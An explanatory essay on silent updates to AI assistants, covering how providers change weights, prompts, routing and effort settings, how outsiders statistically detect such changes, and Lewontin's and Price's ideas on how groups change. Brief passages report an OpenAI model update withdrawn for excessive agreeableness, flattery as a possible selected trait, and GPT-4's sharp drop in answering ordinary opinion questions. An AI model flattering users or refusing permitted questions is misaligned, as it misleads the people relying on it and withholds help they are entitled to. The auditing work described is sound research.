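# Silent updates to AI products: one changing individual or a series of variants?

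## How an AI assistant changes while keeping its name

A chat assistant is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Its main component is a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A good deal of more ordinary software surrounds the model. All of it runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can replace almost any part overnight without users installing anything, and very often the assistant's name stays the same.

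Here, a product is whatever users interact with under one such name: the model or models, with their instructions, settings and surrounding software. An in-place update changes a product but keeps its name. It is a silent update if the developer does not tell users about it, or tells them that something changed but not what. These updates reach many people. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, that hundreds of millions of people rely on its quick-answer model day to day.

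In-place updates also raise a question about identity. If a company can replace everything under a name, piece by piece, does the name refer to one individual that changes, or to a series of different things in turn? Philosophers of biology have long argued over similar questions, because whether a claim about evolution is true can depend on what counts as an individual. Applying the question to AI assistants requires knowing what their pieces are.

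### The parts of an assistant

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. The developer sets them through training, which involves running enormous amounts of text through the model, measuring how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The first large training run produces a model that continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of its own attempts. Most of an assistant's manner comes from this stage. The weights stop changing when training stops, and conversations don't alter them. What ChatGPT "remembers" about a user is text that the software stores elsewhere and adds to the model's input later. One fixed set of weights is called a version or checkpoint.

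Post-training costs far less than the initial training run, so a developer can repeat it often. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes*, a public log of model changes, that staff keep adding good data, removing bad data and trying new methods, guided by user feedback. These updates can change much more than tone. In January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The model kept its name but could now draw on about seven more months of world events, and it also used more emoji.

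The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer's software places before the user's first message. The model receives it as text, like the user's messages, so a developer can change an assistant's behavior by editing a few sentences, without any training. On 12 May 2025, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system instructions so that requests for pictures would more reliably trigger the image generator. On 22 January 2026, it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, its quick-answer model at the time, more conversational, and titled the entry "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". Nothing in either entry suggests that the model's weights changed.

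Other instructions come from users. ChatGPT's paying users can save up to 5,000 characters of their own instructions and choose the assistant's style, warmth and use of emoji. Instructions can also come with installed software. In July 2026, *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, a change by sayan-oai to the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, updated the tool's instructions for the model GPT-5.6 and its figures for how much text the model can take in at once. Until then, the stable release of Codex still had the older set, although the main code had already been updated, so two people could use the same model through the same tool with different instructions.

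A router is software that picks which model answers a given message. In 2026, 9to5Mac described automatic routing as the defining feature of GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default in August 2025. Depending on the request, ChatGPT either answered quickly or used slower reasoning. A developer can change the routing rule, with or without changing the models. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was routing messages that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant to handle such messages equally well and began routing them back to that model. Someone who sent ChatGPT the same distressed message in September and again in November may well have reached two different models.

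OpenAI has since changed the rule again. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate log that covers the whole product, it retired automatic switching from quick answers to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety purposes. Usage limits can also change which model answers. In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT moved users who reached their GPT-5.5 Instant limit to a smaller model that they could not choose from the menu, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced that smaller model with another.

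An assistant's thinking time can also change. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an effort setting controls how long it does this. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, models in a family differ roughly in size and in the computing used to train them, while the effort setting controls the computing used for each answer. Lowering the setting without changing the weights makes answers faster, but the model does less work on hard problems.

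OpenAI reduced the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking twice in early 2026. The model offered several levels, including Light, Standard and Extended. On 10 January, OpenAI lowered Light and Standard after observing that users prefer faster responses, and it unintentionally lowered Extended too. On 3 February it lowered Standard slightly further, citing its tests, and on 4 February it restored Extended to its earlier level. People who had chosen Extended for longer reasoning had been getting less of it for 25 days under the same label. Standard and Light stayed at their lower levels. The current model log has no separate entry for 10 January. The cut appears in an entry dated 4 February, where OpenAI adds that it periodically adjusts the default based on ongoing experiments.

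It is a useful case because so little else was going on. OpenAI reported no new weights and no new instructions, only a change to a number, and paying customers got a different service. (In June 2026 the company did the reverse. It renamed Standard "Medium" and Extended "High", so that the label changed and the setting behind it, by OpenAI's account, carried over.)

The lowest layer is the serving software, which runs the finished model on the chips. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 20% cut in its serving costs, which it credited partly to improved kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of that summer, had written some of them. OpenAI also uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next several word fragments and the main model checks the guesses in one pass. When this works as designed, it speeds up the answer without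 changing its content. Kernels can change the content, because two kernels that do the same sum can round it differently, and when two possible next words are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one is chosen. OpenAI has invested in tools that check whether new kernels compute correctly, which suggests that their correctness can't be assumed.

### Snapshots and aliases

Programmers use OpenAI's models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and each request includes a model name. That name can be a snapshot, which is dated and which OpenAI intends to keep on one version, or an alias, which OpenAI can switch to a different version. The difference matters to anyone who has tested a program against a model, because the results may not hold after the version changes.

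On 27 March 2025, OpenAI put an improved GPT-4o behind the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to bring the same improvements to a dated model some weeks later. Programmers who wanted the new behaviour immediately had to use an alias that OpenAI might later point to another version. The 10 February 2026 update of GPT-5.2 Instant was also available to programmers through an alias, "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). By May, the alias no longer included a version number. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* gave it as "chat-latest", a name that can stay the same even when OpenAI replaces the whole family of models behind it.

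People who use ChatGPT in a browser do not have the choice. The model names in its menu work in practice as aliases, although they look like the names of particular models.

### The record for 2026

OpenAI's two logs cover its updates over most of a year. The table lists updates through the end of October that changed a product but not its name.

| Date (2026) | Name that stayed | What OpenAI reported |
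|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | New system prompt; more conversational default personality |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone; the most important information comes first |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better follow-up tone; fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read; fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers; canvas, a side panel for writing and code, removed |
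| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at finding the aim behind a question and meeting several requirements at once |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More reliable facts; more focused answers; a slider for effort |
| 16 October | GPT-6 Pro | Faster answers; better use of tools; several agents working in parallel |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the February update, "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better." Most of the entries are similar, and only the January one makes clear which part of the product OpenAI changed. A more fluent answer, for example, could come from new weights or new instructions.

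There is better evidence for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model. In it, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant as first released, after the May update and after the June update, and gave each version its own column of scores, as if they were three models. One test simulates long conversations about self-harm in which the user pushes for a harmful reply, and measures the share of the model's messages that stay within OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.816. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.839 at release, 0.852 after the May update and 0.967 after the June update.

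The change of name from 5.3 to 5.5 came with a gain of about 2 points in a hundred, and the two later updates, which kept the name, added nearly 13 more. On gory content, the score fell from 0.812 to 0.604 with the new name, then rose to 0.797 and 0.827 with the updates that kept it. OpenAI built these tests from hard cases, so the scores don't show how often the assistant fails in everyday use, and the company warns that they vary somewhat from run to run. Even so, a user who relied on the version number to tell whether behaviour had changed would have been misled both when the number changed and when it stayed the same.

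The same system card describes two versions in use at once under one name. On 6 August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while people who used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, or in ChatGPT's separate mode for longer tasks, stayed on the July version. Because the versions shared a name, OpenAI distinguished them by month, as "July" and "August". Someone with ChatGPT open in one window and Codex in another could be talking to both versions.

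Something similar seems to have happened in the autumn. GPT-6 Sol arrived in Codex and the long-task mode on 22 September, and ordinary chat got a model of the same name on 7 October. OpenAI wrote that the models in Codex and the long-task mode were not changing, and on the same day it published a new system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), subtitled "October 2026 update". But when OpenAI released an improved GPT-6 Sol for Codex on 29 September, it called the model GPT-6.1 Sol. The record doesn't show what rule, if any, OpenAI uses to decide when a change gets a new number.

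### Three degrees of silence

How much users learn about an update varies, and the differences are worth naming.

Developers sometimes update a model without notice. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of answers, but its automatic monitoring then detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI's model log has an entry for the withdrawal but none for the release, so a reader of the log would have learned of the version only when it was being withdrawn. If the monitoring had found nothing, the log might still have no entry for it. Any count of updates based on a developer's own log is therefore a minimum.

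Sometimes a company announces an update without describing what changed. OpenAI's whole entry for 5 November 2024 is a sentence to the effect that it had updated GPT-4o mini, with a list of the users who would get it. OpenAI was more candid in its entry for 12 August of that year, about GPT-4o. It opened with the app-store formula "Bug fixes and performance improvements", apparently as a joke at its own expense, then explained that users in experiments tended to prefer the new model. It wrote that it would like to tell people exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still unfinished research. One can doubt how hard the company tried, but a developer can know from a trial that people prefer the new version without knowing what they like about it.

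Developers sometimes give full notice of an update while keeping the model's name. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI listed what it had changed in GPT-5.5 Instant and what it had removed. By the definition above, this is an in-place update but not a silent one. Even a full notice describes what the developer intended, which may differ from the result. In its notice for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised a more proactive assistant, but it reverted the update four days later because the model had become overly agreeable.

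Whether users learn of an update also depends on which log they read. OpenAI listed the updates of 24 June and 6 August 2026 in its ChatGPT log but not in its model log, which goes from 28 May to 9 July and then to 18 August. For the many users who read neither log, every update in the table was silent unless the press reported it.

### One individual or many

People who write about these updates sometimes describe one thing changing and sometimes one thing replacing another, and in conversation nobody minds the switch. Zac Hall's headline for the June update, *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*, describes a single model that now works differently, but a few lines down he writes that OpenAI is releasing "a new version" of that model. OpenAI also mixes the two descriptions. In August it said it was "updating ChatGPT" with models that would "replace"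 GPT-5.5 Instant.

Whether an updated assistant is one changing individual or a series of variants matters when someone claims that assistants evolve, or that the market or the developer's testing selects for flattering ones. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference (inheritance). These conditions can apply to things other than organisms, but one cannot check them without first saying what the individuals are. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, had at least three versions between May and August 2026. If each version counts as an individual, Lewontin's conditions could plausibly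 be met, since the versions differed measurably, each presumably took over a great deal from the one before, and OpenAI kept the latest in service at the expense of the others. If the product counts as the individual, there was one GPT-5.5 Instant, which changed twice. There were then no others under its name for it to differ from or outlast, and the changes were part of its own life history.

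## How outsiders detect an unannounced change, and what they cannot learn

A developer's log lists only the updates the developer chose to report, so an independent record has to come from the assistant's answers. Outsiders can ask a fixed set of questions, ask them again later, and compare the answers. But assistants answer the same question differently even when nobody has changed anything. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Outsiders therefore have to show that the two sets of answers differ by more than this random variation.

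### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave eight tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. The study measured how much behaviour could change under one name in three months. It didn't uncover an unannounced change, because OpenAI openly offered both versions as dated snapshots. The table gives GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks.

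| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Research questions that take several steps | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Opinion-poll questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
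| Sensitive questions | 21.0% answered | 5.0% answered |

On the eighth task, visual puzzles, GPT-4 gained about two points. GPT-3.5 moved the other way on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of ability. A model can have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt, and developers often repeat the post-training that affects what it displays. They also found that the prime-number test in the study's first version used 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called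 almost everything composite.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the figures in the table come from that revision. Accuracy still fell, so the complaint about the primes no longer applies. But the revised data support the rest of the objection. In June GPT-4 answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers, although half were prime, and always giving that answer would score 50%. Its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4 because it had stopped writing out the steps that the prompt asked for. Since GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer every time, its score of 51% is little evidence of what it could do with a different prompt.

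The 84% in March is also somewhat suspect. Chen and colleagues drew their composites evenly from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two in three composites end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84%. GPT-4 may not have done this, but the published examples are consistent with it. It correctly rejected 16450 because it ends in 0, and 9175 after dividing it by 5. For 19997, it listed the primes to try and stated that none divides it, but showed no divisions. It also wrote that 4323 is not divisible by 3, although it equals 3 × 1,441. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with factors below 30 to prevent this kind of shortcut.

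The evidence for a lost ability is even weaker for code. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its programs in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the programs from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June.

So the objection holds, but as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, it doesn't help a programmer whose software broke in June. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The dispute hardly matters for detecting an update, because GPT-4's behaviour had plainly changed.

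### How many questions a test needs

The change was plain because it was large. Suppose an auditor asks one set of questions in March and a separate set of the same kind in June. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change. (Statisticians call that second figure the test's power.) If the true scores are p₁ and p₂, the number of questions needed at each date is roughly

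n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The bracket measures the scatter in the scores, and the divisor is the square of the difference between the two scores. For a fall from 84% to 51%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.384 ÷ 0.109, or about 28 questions at each date. For a fall from 84% to 80%, it gives 7.84 × 0.294 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,440.

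Small changes take many questions to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the change. Detecting GPT-4's fall on the medical exam, from 86.6% to 82.4%, would take about 1,160 questions at each date. Using the same questions both times reduces that number, because each answer can be compared with the earlier answer to the same question. Only 12.2% of GPT-4's exam answers changed between the two dates, so about 540 questions would be enough. Detecting the improvement in code from 52% to 70% would take about 110 problems by the formula for separate sets. Chen and colleagues had 50, so I would not rely on that improvement as evidence that GPT-4 had become a better programmer.

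Repeated testing produces more false alarms and costs money. An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changes. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day on a standard set of tasks, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing whole distributions

A score leaves out most of the information in an answer. Two versions of a model can get the same number of questions right but word their answers differently, so a test that compares wording can detect a change from far fewer answers than one that compares scores. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test to check companies that rent out access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the original model and compare its answers with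 those from a company's version.

The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the original model and from the company's service, then counts the positions in each pair of answers that hold the same token. If both sources run the same model in the same way, a mixed pair, with one answer from each source, should agree about as often as two answers from a single source. Suppose two answers from the original agree in 20 positions out of 50 on average, two from the service agree in 22, and a mixed pair agrees in 15. The difference score is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. Identical sources would score about 0.

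To check whether a score of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, and computes the score again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the random groups almost never score as high as 12, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ. This is called a permutation test, and most of the later methods use some form of it.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations. These included quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits to save money, and watermarking, which adds faint patterns in word choice to mark text as machine-made. The test also detected brief extra training more than half the time, even when Gao and colleagues had trained the model on code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. This suggests that training on one subject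 changes answers about others.

In the summer of 2024, they tried it on 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company), and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Some differed a lot. Perplexity's version of the small Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's original as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

A company can make a change harder for the test to detect by applying it to only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated this by sending a share of requests to a quantized copy of the model. When the copy answered one request in five, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which was no better than its false-alarm rate. Software trained to recognise a model's style was about 50% accurate at telling quantized models from the originals, no better than guessing. Asking the model to identify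 itself didn't help much either, because it usually named only its family, and a system prompt could make it name another company's.

*API-TAIL* (2026) detects partial substitution better than earlier work. It looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. This matters because honest companies run the same model with different settings, and a cruder test flags those differences as fraud. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered one request in ten, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 trials.

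### Watching a single token

All these tests compare a service with a known original. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's weights, so an outsider watching for updates has to compare the service with its own earlier behavior, often enough to tell when a change happened.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect unannounced changes. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these probabilities. They vary slightly between identical requests because the service processes requests in batches and on different chips, so the auditor repeats the request, averages the results for each token, and compares the averages from two periods. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single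 step of extra training. Checking every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where users might have expected the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. These included a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024, which showed no change between June and December 2025. This is some evidence that OpenAI's dated snapshots stay fixed, as their names imply.

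When Chauvin and colleagues asked companies about the earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also depends on companies choosing to return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses near-ties, where a rounding difference can decide the next word. Suppose a model gives two tokens equal scores, and a small update then raises one score by 0.01. The chance of drawing the favoured token is now 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.01/T)), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, that chance rises from 50% to 50.25%, and by the sample-size formula above, an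 auditor would need more than 600,000 answers at each date to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to over 99.99%, and a handful of answers is enough.

The auditor sends thousands of very short inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows. Most inputs get the same reply every time. The auditor keeps five that don't, samples each 50 times as a reference, and then sends each one three times per check. If nothing has changed and each input has two equally likely replies, an input has a 1 in 4 chance of getting three identical replies, so the chance that all five do is about 1 in 1,000.

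In 23 days of checking 53 endpoints once a day, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company Together AI had pointed the name of an older Mistral model at a different, larger one. The test had detected a change, but identifying it as a switch to another model required the changelog.

### Changed answers from unchanged weights

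An AI product's answers can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traced a month of complaints about worse answers from its assistant Claude to three faults in the software and machines that run its models.

The first fault, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's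 code to run on its chips. The software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, and the bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one.

Anthropic wrote that its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Small declines are hard to detect with such tests. Suppose a model normally scores 84% on a test and, in the worst case, fails every misrouted request. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its score falls to 83.3%, and detecting the drop would take about 47,000 questions before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls to about 71%, and 150 questions each time would be enough.

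A similar case in 2026 involved changes to the product around the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic explained why its programming tool Claude Code had seemed worse that spring. On 4 March it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium and explained the change to users in the tool. On 26 March it released a change meant to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume, but a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, which a later test found had reduced performance by 3%. By 20 April it had undone or fixed all three. The changes did not affect the API or, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes, the model's weights.

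That last detail is a problem for auditors because every method described so far sends its questions through an API. Someone who had tracked Claude's token probabilities perfectly that spring would have recorded none of these changes, even though Claude Code was producing worse work for its users. A fault in the serving software can also set off an alarm when the model version hasn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model.

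### What the answers don't reveal

An auditor who had ruled out every other cause and knew that the weights were new would still not know whether the developer had trained the old version a little further or trained a new model from scratch and given it the old name. The difference matters if identity depends on descent as well as on behaviour, and the size of a change in the answers is a poor guide to which of these happened. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 carried Llama's name, but its answers were as far from the original's as those of a different company's model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

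A developer who knows the order of its own training data can test whether another model descends from its own. A language model tends to memorize the later parts of its training data slightly better than the earlier parts, and further training does not entirely erase this pattern. The developer can therefore check whether the other model predicts the later passages better. The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 when Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models on their own training data, but it becomes clear over enough passages. They tested more than 40 models that other people had made by further training two open families, and for all but six, the odds of so strong a pattern arising by chance were at most about one in 100 million. They also found that a widely studied model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, had apparently been trained on different data than its documentation stated.

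Other tests need less access to the models. *Stemma* (2026) requires next-token scores from the older model but only text from the suspected relative. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models agree more often than would be expected by chance or from a set of unrelated control models. An outsider could try this on ChatGPT with enough saved answers from the old version. But the natural controls would be other companies' models, and a new model that OpenAI trained from scratch on much the same data might well resemble the old one more than those controls do. The right control would be a model trained from scratch on the same data, which only OpenAI could supply.

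## Two ways a group can change: its members change, or their proportions do

In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), Richard Lewontin argued that a group of things can change in two ways, and that Darwin's theory differed from earlier theories of historical change because they had used only one of them.

In transformational change, a group changes because its members do. Lewontin's example from modern science is the stars, which change as a group because each one burns steadily for a long time, swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and finally goes out. He found the same form in Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory of evolution, proposed half a century before Darwin's. In Lamarck's theory, giraffes came to have longer necks because each giraffe stretched its neck toward the treetops and passed the change on to its young.

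In variational change, the members of a group differ from one another, and the group changes because some types become more common and others disappear. The members need not change. On Darwin's account, giraffes with longer necks had more offspring, so long necks spread even if no giraffe's neck ever grew from stretching.

Suppose a population has 50 dark moths and 50 pale ones, and young moths inherit their parent's colour. If a dark moth leaves twice as many surviving young as a pale one, the ratio of dark to pale doubles each generation. If the population stays at 100, about 67 moths are dark after one generation and 80 after two. With an advantage of only 10%, reaching 80 takes about 15 generations. The population has darkened, though no moth has changed colour. Now suppose each of 100 stars cools from 6,000 to 4,000 degrees and so turns redder. Their average temperature falls by 2,000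 degrees, though no star has disappeared and no new one has formed.

The two moth counts alone, 50 and then 80, don't show which kind of change happened, because 30 pale moths turning dark would give the same figures. Determining which one happened requires tracking individual moths.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this contrast with a classroom in which every child reads at a certain level. Each child may have learned to read at that level, or the school may have admitted only children who already could. Selective admission explains why the room contains only such readers, but whether it also explains why any particular child can read at that level is disputed.

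Variational change is a broader category than selection. If a storm happens to kill more pale moths than dark ones, the proportions change. Biologists usually call this drift, not selection, because the difference in colour did not cause the change.

### Whether only living things change this way

Lewontin claimed that no historical process except the evolution of living organisms has the variational form, "at least as far as we know". *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, describes several apparent exceptions. In one, the immune system makes many different antibodies more or less at random, and when a cell's antibodies bind to an invader, that cell multiplies at the expense of others. Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet proposed this in the 1950s, so it was well known by 1983. Lewontin could reply that immune cells are alive, and that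 this is evolution on a small scale inside a body.

Learning by trial and error is harder to explain away. An animal tries new behaviours haphazardly and keeps the ones that work. The brain registers a good result and generates something similar later, but the behaviour itself doesn't reproduce. Godfrey-Smith thinks psychologists who explained all learning this way overstated the role of blind trial, since people can also reason and plan. But Lewontin's definition requires only that some types persist while others disappear. It doesn't mention reproduction, so the school in Sober's example meets it by admitting some children and turning others away.

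The claim is more plausible if it concerns long histories in which sorting acts repeatedly on new variation. Even then it is open to challenge, because economists have described industries similarly, with firms as the members. Godfrey-Smith treats this as a matter of degree. A process is more Darwinian, for example, if small improvements can accumulate and if successful variants spread by reproducing. He also mentions that Empedocles and Lucretius, long before Darwin, imagined an early age in which monsters appeared and perished. Their accounts included variation and sorting, but only one round of it.

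Lewontin's idea of transformation included more than the definition requires. In the theories he had in mind, among them those of Marx, Freud and Piaget, change comes from inside the thing that changes and follows a fixed order of stages, and the outside world can only start the process or block it. By that standard, children taught to read would hardly count as transforming, since much of the cause is outside them. It seems better to keep only the definition. Lewontin himself rejects the idea that organisms develop by unfolding a fixed program. He describes tropical vines whose leaves take one form on the ground, another on a tree trunk and others higher up. Light and gravity help determine which form a vine takes, and it can change from any form to any other.

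He also rejects the picture of organisms as passive material that the environment sorts. In the simple version of Darwinism, an organism O evolves in response to its environment E, while the environment changes by laws of its own:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E)

Here dO/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which the organism and the environment change. Lewontin replaces the equation for the environment with dE/dt = g(O, E), because organisms change their own surroundings. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, and hardwoods take their place. The land-dwelling ancestors of sea lions at first used the water only a little. Each small adaptation to swimming made the water a larger part of their lives, which favoured further adaptation. Selection therefore acts on organisms, but they also help determine which traits it favours. The change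 in sea lions is still variational on this account, since some types replaced others, but the members play an active part in it.

### When both happen at once

In many groups the members change and are sorted in the same period. The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits the total change in a group's average into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Each member at the start has a value z for some trait, such as reading level. Its relative fitness, w, is the number of members at the end that are linked to it, divided by the average number for the group. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is called the selection term. It is positive when members with high values of z tend to have more of these links. Δz is the difference in z between a member and those linked to it at the end, and E is the average across the group. The remaining part, which uses E and Δz,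 can be called the change term.

The link is usually reproduction, but Godfrey-Smith points out that it can also be persistence. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* (2024) combines the two by counting a surviving individual as one of its own offspring. The equation can therefore cover a group whose members don't reproduce, such as a classroom.

Suppose 12 children share a room, six reading at level 2 and six at level 4, for an average of 3. Four of the weaker readers leave, which raises the average to 3.5. Each of the remaining eight then gains one level, which raises the average to 4.5. Sorting added 0.5 (the selection term), and the children's own progress added 1 (the change term). The room improved by both variation and transformation, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two it was.

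The equation's arithmetic is always right, but finding out what caused a change also requires knowing the order of events. Suppose instead that all six weaker readers catch up to level 4 during the year, the stronger ones stay where they are, and four of the children who caught up leave on the last day. The average has risen from 3 to 4. The equation uses the children's levels at the start, so it gives 0.5 to selection and 0.5 to change. Yet all 12 children were reading at level 4 before anyone left, so the departures made no difference to the average.

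The two processes can work in opposite directions in wild animals. *Climate warming and Bergmann's rule through time*, a review of changes in body size, describes a population of Soay sheep that became smaller even though selection favoured larger animals. The fall in average size therefore didn't mean that small sheep were doing better. Yellow-bellied marmots became larger, but growth rates explained 52% of that change and selection only 3%. Red-billed gulls became smaller, although researchers detected no selection on size.

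Sorting can also leave the average unchanged. Godfrey-Smith describes two large and two small individuals that reproduce asexually. The large ones have more offspring, but one of those offspring is small, so the next generation again has two of each. If large counts as 2 and small as 1, the selection term is +0.25 and the change term is −0.25. A group that looks stable may therefore be undergoing a good deal of selection.

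That example also shows that the change term covers more than transformation. A large parent had a small offspring, but no individual grew or shrank. The same thing can happen to a whole population. According to Lewontin, normal fruit flies have about 1,100 light-receptor cells in each eye if they develop at 15°C, and about 750 if they develop at 30°C. If a laboratory raised the temperature from 15°C to 30°C between generations, the average would fall by about 350, although no adult fly would have lost any cells and no type of fly would have done better than another.

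So the two kinds of change can happen together, and they don't cover every case. A group can change because its members change, because some members last or multiply more than others, or because new members differ from the ones they came from. Biologists have a version of Price's equation that separates these causes. *The evolution of labile traits in sex‐ and age‐structured populations* describes how it divides a change in the average into selection through survival and reproduction, changes within a lifetime such as growth, and differences between parents and offspring. The equation also accounts for the population's mix of ages. Researchers have used it on the Soay sheep, the marmots, and red deer whose average birth weight seemed not to change.

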